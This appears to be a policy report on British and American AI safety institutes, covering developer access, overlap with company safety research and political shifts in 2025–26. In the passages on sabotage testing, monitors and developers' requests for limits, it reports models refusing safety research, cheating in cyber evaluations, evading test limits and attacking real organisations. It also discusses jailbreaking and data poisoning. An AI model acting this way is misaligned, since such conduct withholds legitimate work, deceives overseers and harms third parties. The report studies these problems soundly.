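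Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that frontier developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluation, under a new regulator. A parliamentary committee then recommended placing evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Labs that train abroad might meet the requirement through the international network of safety institutes. If Australia adopts this arrangement, a British or American test could count towards compliance with Australian law, which would give developers a legal reason to give those institutes access.

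The committee also addresses the fear that scientists' knowledge will be used in prosecutions. It would extend rules that stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently. Britain could use a similar rule between its institute and any new regulator. None of the Australian proposals is law.

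### Open-weight models and public computers

Open-weight models give researchers the deepest access without anyone's permission. In 2025 the US institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. Evaluators can read an open-weight model's activations, retrain it and attack it for as long as they like. Developers usually don't release the training data, but researchers can avoid this problem by training a model themselves.

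In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at the UK institute, Oxford and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI removed text related to biological weapons from a training set, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the knowledge, and the filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities. No developer could have vetoed the subject. However, the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers found that a model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Only a frontier developer, or someone with a developer's budget, can test whether the filter works as well on a model the size of GPT-6 Astra.

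Research on open models is valuable because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, but this research can't replace early access to closed models. If a dangerous ability first appears in an unreleased Anthropic model, an institute that studies only open models will learn of it later, perhaps from news reports.

Publicly owned computers can help with this kind of work, but not with building a rival to the frontier models. Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has ample capacity to run and retrain open models. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, which is typical for a large training run, the whole machine would need about 21 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. No other researcher could use it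 during that time, and the leading models would have advanced by the end.

California is further behind. Its planned public cloud, CalCompute, still needs money, and the governor's panel proposed funding it through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The surcharge has an advantage over donations because companies would fund public research without choosing it, but it would raise less if they bought fewer audits.

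### What dependence costs an institute

Two weeks before a launch, the UK institute might find that anyone can strip a model's safeguards in an hour. It might tell the company, which fixes part of the problem and launches on time. If the institute then published the result and the company's share price or reputation suffered, nothing in the public agreements would stop the company from giving the institute three days with its next model instead of ten and blaming a tight schedule. The institute couldn't prove that this was a punishment, and it would know that when deciding whether to publish.

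In several recorded cases, an institute or a parliament got less than it asked for. The latest began in autumn 2026, when METR wrote a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version, and the company declined because the redacted passages could help other developers. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked again for a copy in confidence. He accepted the commercial case against publishing the report but not against showing it privately to MPs.

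| When | What happened | Reason on record | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Developers refused to hand Britain their models' weights | Secrecy, and fear that other governments would ask | TIME |
| Spring 2024 | Three of four developers had not given the UK institute the early access it requested | Not stated | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| September 2025 | The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Charnock and colleagues |
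| September 2026 | Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute | Only US organisations had access | ITPro |
| September 2026 | The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers | US officials wanted to review them first | Stan |
| December 2026 | Anthropic declined to give MPs METR's unredacted report | Commercially sensitive content | Byrne |

None of the recorded reasons concerns a finding that a developer disliked. The case that comes closest to looking suspicious is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld not long after the UK institute published a post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the earlier Mythos 5. ITPro notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. But American policy is a better explanation than the post, because Anthropic withheld the new model from everyone outside the United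 States. The post can hardly have surprised Anthropic, which had already disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations.

Retaliation may be rare because developers seldom need it. After the developers refused to hand over their weights in 2023, British officials conceded privately that they had been wrong even to ask. The officials had learned which requests to avoid, so no company had to object to a finding. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime". An official who thinks this way may drop an awkward study before proposing it, which leaves no record of a refusal.

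Outsiders might hope to see the effect in what the institute publishes, but it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. It cites security and intellectual property, which are both legitimate reasons. A working method for getting anthrax instructions out of a chatbot, for example, should not be on a website. But the institute could give the same reasons for withholding a result that was merely embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference. Parliament could ask a committee of security-cleared members to review a sample of the unpublished work, which would reveal much more than counting the critical reports the institute publishes.

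Developers also depend on the institutes, which gives the institutes some protection. Jack Clark of Anthropic has called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", and the think tank CEPA, which quotes him, adds that the institutes have national-security information that the companies lack. A company may need someone who has seen classified research to judge whether its model's advice on a nerve agent is accurate. The institutes' experts also try to break a company's product for free, which gives it a chance to fix weaknesses before criminals find them. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and security experts widely cited the findings it released six days later.

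A developer that cut off the institute would lose all of this and probably draw attention from MPs and newspapers. This deterrent best protects research that developers find useful, such as finding flaws they can repair. It gives less protection to a study of whether a company should have trained the model at all, because a developer loses nothing when that work stops.

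## Do the institutes duplicate developers' own safety research?

Frontier developers test their own models before an institute sees them, so governments may be paying to repeat some of that work. Whether this is wasteful depends on what the institute learns beyond what the developer has already shown.

An institute duplicates a developer's research when it asks the same question, uses the same method and produces no new information. It replicates the research when it checks the developer's answer independently, with its own tests and staff. It complements the research when it studies a question that developers have left aside.

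Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 98% of requests to write malware. An institute that sent the model the company's own prompts and got 98% again would duplicate the test. If it wrote new prompts and let skilled attackers work on the model for a week, it would replicate the research and might get a very different number. A study of whether ordinary criminals can use the malware would complement the company's work.

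Even rerunning the company's prompts would have some value, because the company has an interest in the result and outsiders can't otherwise tell whether it reported the figure honestly. Duplication is a bigger worry in research on methods. If Anthropic publishes a way to read a model's internal signals, along with the code, any university can check it, and a government laboratory has less reason to develop the same technique. In 2023 the UK government promised that its institute would do research that companies and universities could not or did not do, and that promise applies most clearly to research on methods.

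### Published counts of safety research

No published count seems to compare institutes with developers topic by topic. The closest study, now two years old, is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 into 11 subjects. It aimed to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies were likely to do anyway.

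Most of the papers were on two subjects. Thirty-one were about better ways of using human feedback to train models, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to turn a model's weights into concepts people can understand. Only nine were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. The companies had published nothing on control, which the Alignment Project now funds.

Delaney and colleagues attributed the pattern to three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful, so a company gains from it even if it cares nothing about safety. They expected companies to do little research on three other subjects: the safety of many AI systems interacting, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can practise finding it.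 That forecast has held up only in part. Anthropic's alignment site has a post on an open-source copy of one such model organism, according to a reader's list in the comments on Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety*.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities, but did not include the institutes. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and copyright. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, so companies protecting their products can't entirely explain the neglect.

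*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 2,328 safety papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model assigned each paper a topic from its title and abstract. Interpretability was the most common, with 657 papers, while 55 were on evaluating dangerous capabilities and 26 on policy and governance. Lawyers and economists rarely publish at these conferences, so the policy and governance count understates the work in that area.

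These totals also show how small the institutes are. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), ten major venues accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety articles. The rest of the top ten are American except for Tsinghua University, so the UK institute is not among them. If the institute repeated other people's research all year, it would hardly affect the field. The main loss would come from wasting the institute's access to unreleased models and secret information, which few others have, on work that anyone could do.

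A fuller comparison could use the corpus behind *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which draws on 35 laboratories and includes papers from the UK institute, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. It would face the problems that Finke's readers raised when he estimated how much of three developers' published work concerns safety. He had counted 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. One reader noted that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site, which Finke had not searched. Another argued that companies rarely publish their most commercially valuable research, so public output can't show how they divide their effort. Institutes also withhold work, for different reasons, so a topic missing from either side's publications may still be one it researches.

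### What the UK institute has published

The American institute stopped publishing its research in 2026, so the British one is easier to examine. Between 4 December 2025 and 26 October 2026, the AI Security Institute published 48 blog posts. Twelve announce partnerships, grants and meetings or set out the institute's general position, and the other 36 describe research, tools or engineering. Based on their titles and one-line summaries, those 36 fall roughly into the groups below, shown beside the closest subjects from Delaney and colleagues' classification of 80 papers by developers.

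| Subject | Institute's posts, 2025–26 | Developers' papers, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that misbehave, and how to oversee and control them | 12 | 7 (power-seeking, honesty, model organisms; none on control) |
| Cyber attack and defence | 9 | 9 (evaluations of all dangers) |
| Evaluation methods and tools | 6 | Included in the 9 above |
| Biological misuse, fraud and safeguards | 4 | 12 (robustness, and removing dangerous knowledge) |
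| Influence on people | 3 | Outside the scope of the count |
| Work and the everyday use of agents | 2 | Outside the scope of the count |
| Human feedback, interpretability and safety by design | 0 | 52 |

Almost two-thirds of the developers' papers covered subjects that none of the institute's 36 posts addressed. That is fairly good evidence against wholesale duplication, but the comparison is rough. The papers and posts come from periods that don't overlap, and a post may represent a week's work or a year's. Some posts could also be classified differently. A post about models cheating in cyber tests, for example, could count under cyber or misbehaviour, and moving three such posts to cyber would make it the largest group. Cyber and misbehaviour together would still account for 21 of the 36 posts.

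The zero in the last row also makes the institute seem less interested than it is. It has presented interpretability work at a conference, and it funds outside alignment research on subjects that the developers also study.

Developers have also moved since 2024, and several now worry publicly about the same misbehaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's grading of nine companies, credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of scheming and misalignment. It also describes new sections on misalignment or loss of control in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute's choice of dangers therefore resembles the developers'. This does not prove duplication, because an institute can share developers' view of which dangers matter most and still do research that they have not done.

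### Who writes with whom

The blog's index does not give every paper's author list, so it can't be used to count developers' employees among the institute's co-authors. No frontier developer appears as a research partner in its 36 summaries. The partners named there include the National Cyber Security Centre, the US institute and Irregular, which worked with the institute on cyber tests.

Other lists show a similar pattern. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published 14 posts on its Red Team's work between February 2025 and November 2026, and two of them mention working with a developer. One covers a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, and the other describes security work with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI (2025) previewed ten papers for the NeurIPS conference. It named EleutherAI and Gray Swan AI, a security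 company, as partners on individual papers, but no frontier developer.

These figures are minimums because one-sentence summaries leave out minor co-authors, and developers' staff are often minor co-authors. Google DeepMind employees appear on 107 of the 2,328 papers in the conference count but probably led only 42. Some of the institute's papers must have such co-authors too, since it has written about chain-of-thought monitoring with researchers from three developers.

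A joint paper avoids duplication because two organisations do the work once. Co-authorship is better evidence of who could influence the research question than of duplication. The data-poisoning study found that an attacker may need less effort than researchers had believed to corrupt a model by planting text in its training data. Anthropic had an obvious interest in learning this, but so did every government department that uses a chatbot. The finding also made the whole industry's products, including Anthropic's, look less secure.

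### Testing what developers had already tested

The institute's cyber evaluations come closest to repeating developers' work, because the companies run cyber tests on every major model. In April 2026 both Anthropic and the institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Anthropic's findings, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, with some runs costing under $50.

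The institute also used capture-the-flag challenges and simulations. The challenges are usually short, self-contained puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the simulations, such as the 32-step attack on a company network, each step depends on the last. The institute found "continued improvement" on the challenges but significant improvement on the simulations.

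That difference is the most useful thing the institute added. We can't tell from a count of flaws whether a model could get from one compromised laptop to control of a company's network. The institute's results suggest that the model improved most at stringing steps together, which a real intruder has to do. The puzzles may have understated the model's progress if earlier models could already solve most of them.

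Within weeks the institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the simulations. Neither company could easily have made that comparison, since neither normally gets to test the other's unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have evaluated each other's models for misalignment in a pilot exercise, so developers can replicate some of each other's safety testing without a government. But they can stop at any time, and each has a commercial interest in how the other looks.

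In May the institute combined its cyber results and estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. Such an estimate, too, requires tests of many companies' models over several years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the previous December, drew on two years of such tests.

Some of the institute's findings about testing methods affect how developers' own results should be interpreted. With Irregular, it showed that evaluators have to let a model use a large amount of computation to see what it can do in a cyberattack. In later work, raising the usual caps on computation changed both the measured ability of a model and how fast the frontier appeared to be advancing. A company that tests its model with a low cap could therefore report a reassuring score without knowing that it understates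 the model's ability. In July 2026 the institute also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and companies' tests of the same kind probably have the same problem.

#### Looking for sabotage

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code, including code for safety research, so a model that quietly sabotaged that research would be dangerous. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would do this when working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to do the safety research.

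A company might overlook that second result, because its safety staff usually want a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal does no visible damage. But a developer that plans to hand safety research to its models needs them to accept the work. If they refuse it more often than ordinary programming, safety research will fall behind the company's other research even without sabotage. A model that recognises the test may also behave well until it is over, so the absence of confirmed sabotage in four models is only mildly reassuring. A developer's version of the test would have the same weakness.

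The institute has since turned to the monitors that companies use to watch their own agents. In July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier developers. Outsiders had no other way to learn whether these monitors work, because the companies run them on their own systems. In November it published a case study of how such tests can mislead. Evaluators have to give the monitor a misbehaving agent to catch, and decide how that agent chooses when to attack. If they make this decision badly, the monitor will seem more reliable than it is. Any developer that cites a high detection rate would have to answer this criticism.

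The institute has also replicated one finding by accident. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents under its supervision took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. A second case elsewhere makes it less likely that one company's faulty set-up was the whole cause, but the institute's set-up had failed too, and in October it announced changes to the security of its test environment.

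#### Breaking safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI improved their security in 2025 after joint testing with the institute. This testing was replication in a more ordinary sense, because both companies had already tested their own protections. Anything the institute found was a problem their testers had missed or had not fixed.

By February 2026 the Red Team had automated part of its work with "boundary point jailbreaking", a technique that generates universal jailbreaks (single attacks that get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests) against the best-defended systems available. This gives outsiders information they can't get from a company's own assurances.

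### Questions developers had left aside

Strauss and colleagues found that companies neglect persuasion, among other areas. In December 2025 the institute published a study in *Science* that used large-scale experiments to examine what makes conversational AI persuasive. It has since studied how the wording of a question affects sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The second project is based on how real users ask this, in five languages and in both text and speech.

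Developers would have mixed feelings about this work. Companies can use research on sycophancy to improve a product, but legislators can also use research on persuasion to judge how much a chatbot could influence an election campaign. Google DeepMind now lists harmful manipulation among the misuse risks in its safety framework, so the gap may be closing.

Any single company would find it hard to publish the institute's comparisons of open-weight models credibly. In mid-2026 the institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An American developer that announced this would look as though it were lobbying against its Chinese competitors. The gap also matters for structural constraints, because a rule that kept a dangerous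 closed model off the market would delay access to its abilities by only a few months if an equally capable open model were on the way. The finding covers only cyber skills, though, and the gap may be wider in other fields.

Two biology studies, both published on 26 October 2026, are more directly about limits. In one, the institute asked whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers control who may use such tools, but that control protects much less if an agent can reconstruct a tool from the paper describing it. In the other, the institute tested whether removing dangerous data before training protects open-weight protein models. The method was effective and left other abilities mostly intact, but someone determined to undo it might be able to do so with further training. Both studies would help a government decide whether restricting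 a model's release is worthwhile, though neither is about forbidding a company to build something.

The institute contributed to a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that popular ones often do not reliably measure what they are meant to measure. This review duplicates very little of developers' own research, since companies advertise their models with benchmark scores. The institute also helped run a public contest with Gray Swan AI in which 2,000 participants got AI agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times, across more than 40 realistic scenarios.

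### Subjects that neither side studies much

The institute gives little attention to labour, market structure and limits on development, and developers' own research does not fill these gaps. The likely cause differs for each gap.

The institute's one post dedicated to labour in the period describes a pilot study, alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models raise workers' productivity on common tasks. A second post analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to find out what people have agents do. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its models, and Google DeepMind has agreed to study economic effects with the institute. Both the institute and the developers have started with how AI is used and how much faster it makes people. A company would much rather quote a figure for productivity than one for lost jobs, but the shared starting point may be chance,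 because productivity on a set task is also far easier to measure. The government also has a separate unit for the subject, which is another reason not to read much into the institute's small output.

None of the posts appears to be about market structure, such as the effects of a few companies owning the leading models. The AI Security Institute says it concentrates on risks that governments have a role in addressing and that could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security. An official could easily read that as excluding competition policy, for which Britain has a separate regulator. That exclusion is harder to defend after September 2026, when the institute lost access to a leading model because a foreign company withheld it. Dependence on a few suppliers seems to meet the institute's own test for a security risk.

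The lack of work on limits to development is harder to explain by a division of labour. An economist at a competition regulator can study market power, but hardly anyone outside the AI field could work out how inspectors would verify that a company had stopped a training run. In 2023 the UK government listed methods for verifying compliance as possible work for its institute, but no title or summary among the 48 posts mentions them. The closest is an October 2026 statement on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, which the institute intends to develop with industry and others.

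Developers have also not defined what would trigger a pause in frontier development, what would end it or who would decide. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Each statement is conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

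The institute and the developers omit the same subject, which is mirroring in the neutral sense. This is only modest evidence that developers caused the institute's omission. Strauss and colleagues found that universities have also neglected some subjects that companies neglect, and an institute without regulatory powers has an ordinary reason to start with things it can test. The companies' public position is also evidence against the idea that they want the subject left alone. If they mean what they say about verifiable terms, a public institute that worked out the verification would help them. If they are using the condition as an excuse, they would prefer that nobody did the work, and the published record looks the same in either case.

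The research questions that the AI Security Institute lists on its website range from how much AI can help with cyberattacks, through alignment and control, to how society can become more resilient as AI spreads. None is about how a government could tell that a developer had paused. Whatever the cause, this omission still counts against the institute by its own standards. Research on verifying a pause would fully complement developers' own research, and the institute could do most of it without a developer's permission.

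## Who changed the institutes' priorities in 2025 and 2026?

Both institutes changed direction after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. These changes are better evidence about developers' influence than the founding plans are, because we know roughly when each one happened, who announced it and what companies were saying at the time. In 2025 politicians renamed both institutes and gave them new instructions, few of which any developer had publicly requested. In autumn 2026 the leading developers asked for limits on AI, but neither institute visibly started work on how to impose them.

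### "Ideological bias"

By March 2025 NIST had revised the contract for members of the US consortium, deleting mentions of AI fairness, AI safety and "responsible AI", according to the Associated Press, which obtained a copy (*Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias*, 2025). NIST now wanted scientists to focus on "reducing ideological bias" to "enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), which credits WIRED with reporting the change, says the deleted phrases came from the list of skills NIST expected of members. The earlier contract had also encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs.

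The new wording came from the president. On 23 January Trump had issued Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Smith thinks the contract echoes the order, and Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* presents the contract change as NIST's response to it. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, also describes a presidential directive that reached government scientists and their outside partners.

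Developers are unlikely to have started this campaign, because they were among its targets. In the same month, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies over past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and reduce biased outputs. The committee's chair, Jim Jordan, wanted to know whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor lawful speech. At a summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance had mocked Google's image generator for depicting George Washington as Black.

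Some fairness research is also commercially useful. Google adopted a skin-tone scale invented by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, and dozens of products at Google and elsewhere now use it, including phone cameras. A company that sells phones in India and Africa wants the camera to work on dark skin, regardless of the president's views. A developer might still have been relieved that a government consortium would no longer measure discrimination in its chatbot. The Associated Press quotes no company on the contract.

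Evaluators could test for both kinds of bias in similar ways. They could send a chatbot the same job application under names that suggest different races, or the same question from supporters of different parties, and compare the answers. Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, told the Associated Press that anyone concerned about ideological bias has recognised the problem that fairness researchers have long worried about. She saw little chance of the two camps working together.

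### The staff cuts

On 19 February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about a seventh of its workforce, and described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted". The administration was mainly dismissing workers on probation, which usually covers the first year in a federal job. Meyer (2025) points out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were that new. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

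The first dismissals were much smaller. On 3 March NIST let 73 probationary workers go, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run the government's semiconductor programme, and none were technical staff.

Elon Musk led the cost-cutting team associated with these dismissals, and his company xAI, a frontier developer, had not joined the consortium. He therefore had some power over the body that tested his competitors' models and might one day test xAI's. But the team was cutting staff across the federal government, and NIST kept the people a developer afraid of tests would most have wanted to remove. xAI signed an access agreement with the institute the following year.

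Meyer reports objections from advocacy groups but none from developers. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said closing the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China".

### From safety to standards and innovation

Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute in June 2025, under Trump's direction according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute's guidance had been voluntary. He told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American and foreign AI systems, track how widely foreign ones are adopted and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

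Parts of this suited developers. Anthropic had asked in March for better government testing of American and foreign models, and every American developer gains if other countries copy American standards. But Lutnick had described most of his approach before the companies submitted their proposals. At his confirmation hearing, about three weeks before Meyer's article of 20 February, he praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" like the US approach to cybersecurity, with voluntary standards that the rest of the world would follow. A developer could have persuaded him earlier in private, but the simpler explanation is that he and Trump already held these views.

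Critics saw the renaming as part of a larger shift in industry's favour. Tech Policy Press connected it with the technology executives seated at the front of Trump's inauguration and the Republican attempt to block state AI laws, and argued that "tech firms are taking advantage of the moment". Carvao (2025) called it a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Both describe the administration's policy fairly, but neither identifies a company that asked for the new mandate, and a president who favours an industry may give it things it hasn't requested.

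Industry's influence is easier to see in the institute's survival. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Carson's group, MacKenzie said the institute's core mission continued because of support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. If that is right, developers helped to keep a body that tests their models, which would make sense if they preferred testing to licensing.

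In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the institute:

- supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy;
- shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition between the United States and China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

At least two of the five amount to helping American companies sell their products. An institute that promotes a product has a reason to test it leniently, even if no company asks it to. The British institute's ministers have a similar conflict, but they put the commercial goals in separate memoranda.

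The institute's director also changed repeatedly. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November the head of NIST was also the institute's acting director. The institute's tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers continued under all these directors and two presidents with opposite views of AI safety, which makes it harder to credit the choice of those subjects to any one official. Security agencies would want such tests under almost any government, though another reason they continued may be that the scientists who ran them stayed while the directors changed.

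### Six task groups instead of five working groups

In May 2026 NIST relaunched the consortium with a focus on "AI innovation and adoption". NIST (2026) based the new scope on Executive Order 14179, the AI Action Plan and a 2020 law on AI research. The Action Plan had recommended using the consortium to develop a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats the relaunch as the result of that recommendation.

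The table pairs each original group with its closest successor. The matches are approximate because NIST has not said which new group took over which work.

| Original working group | Closest task group, May 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Evaluation and Measurement Methods; Chemical and Biological Security | Kept, with NIST restarting the chemical and biological group from the old consortium |
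| Risk management for generative AI | Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Narrowed to a toolkit for assessing risks and impacts |
| Red-teaming | Part of BENGAL | Lost its own group, though BENGAL studies how easily people can attack language models |
| Synthetic content | None | Lost |
| Safety and security | None, apart from the chemical and biological group | Lost as a general subject |
| None | Zero Drafts | Added, to write early drafts of standards for testing AI systems |
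| None | Documentation Cards | Added, to write templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| None | BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) | Added, with IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies |

The loss of the synthetic content group went against what some companies wanted, since Digimarc and Adobe had both welcomed its work in 2024. Frontier developers, whose models generate the images that others want labelled, may have minded less. Neither side seems to have published a request for the change.

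BENGAL is aimed at intelligence analysts, so the government is the obvious customer for its research. The group will look for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that analysts can rely on language models. Its name includes the word "bias", but NIST does not mention discrimination in describing the group.

The Zero Drafts group may give companies the most new influence. Under the consortium's contract, NIST has the final decision on what members produce. But the group will write standards with outside participants and submit them to a process led by the private sector, where NIST doesn't have the final say. Companies that can afford to send engineers to standards meetings for years will probably do well in that process. American governments have relied on private standards bodies for decades, so officials' own preference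 is enough to explain the change, but it favours developers whoever proposed it.

By October the consortium also had a Task Group 8, on what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them, according to ExecutiveGov. The number suggests that NIST had added at least two groups since May. NIST promises the complete list of activities only to members, so outsiders may not learn what the other groups do. NIST also warns that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities", which means that it and the government can redirect the work.

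The wording of the membership page had also changed by then. NIST wanted expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology" and "Super Intelligence Governance", along with workforce skills, psychometrics and economic analysis. The list still omitted safety and fairness. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and developers gain almost nothing from its use in a form for university statisticians. Some developers were still members, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk.

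### Britain exchanges safety for security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the British institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name would reflect a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not study bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also have a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office.

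Ministers gave two accounts of how much had changed. The press release described the institute as "recast" but quoted Kyle as saying its work "won't change". In a written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better matched "the priorities they have always focussed on". Meyer, however, recalls that bias against minorities was among the worries that led both governments to create institutes in 2023.

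Kyle was mostly right about the research, because the institute had not made bias central to the tests it published in 2024 and so had little to drop. Kyle (2025) also told the chair of the Commons science committee that dangers could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, citing an international report led by Yoshua Bengio. This kept a subject that "security" might seem to exclude, and the institute went on to study misbehaving AI agents extensively.

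The change mattered more for who could study bias. Kyle wrote that his department was already handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. But the institute had the arrangements for early access to developers' models, so a team studying discrimination elsewhere in the department would have had to negotiate its own access or rely on public products. The government has since abolished the department, which makes his statement less reassuring.

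Anthropic is the obvious company to suspect, because the government announced an agreement with it in the same press release. In his quoted statement, Dario Amodei discussed using Claude in public services and continuing to work with the institute on capabilities and security risks, but did not mention bias or the new name. A security focus suits a company that has long emphasised the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, but the institute's existing work would have suited it too. Kyle also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which American developers facing Chinese competitors would have welcomed.

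Washington's influence is at least as plausible an explanation. Vance had called for less AI regulation in Paris that same week, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle told the Munich audience that Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", which was closer to Vance's tone than to Rishi Sunak's in 2023. Kyle said the change matched public expectations of such a body. This doesn't prove that American pressure caused the change, and Britain had its own reasons to court investment. As in the United States, politicians spoke before the companies, which said little.

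### Developers ask for limits

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got round the limits on a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had broken into other organisations during evaluations, and the British institute had a similar failure.

Developers then asked governments for more than testing. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

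These proposals differ considerably in strength. Embedded evaluators are a deeper form of access, and a company can offer them without any law. Coordination on pace could become a structural constraint if someone enforced it. Mandatory rules could be as light as a duty to report incidents or as strong as a power to block a release, and companies would find some much easier to accept than others.

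### What Washington did

The White House replied on 29 September with the voluntary accord on super intelligence. OpenAI, which had asked for mandatory rules less than three weeks earlier, signed it with Anthropic and four other companies. The accord sets no penalties, so it puts developers under almost none of the compulsion OpenAI had asked for. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, according to the Associated Press.

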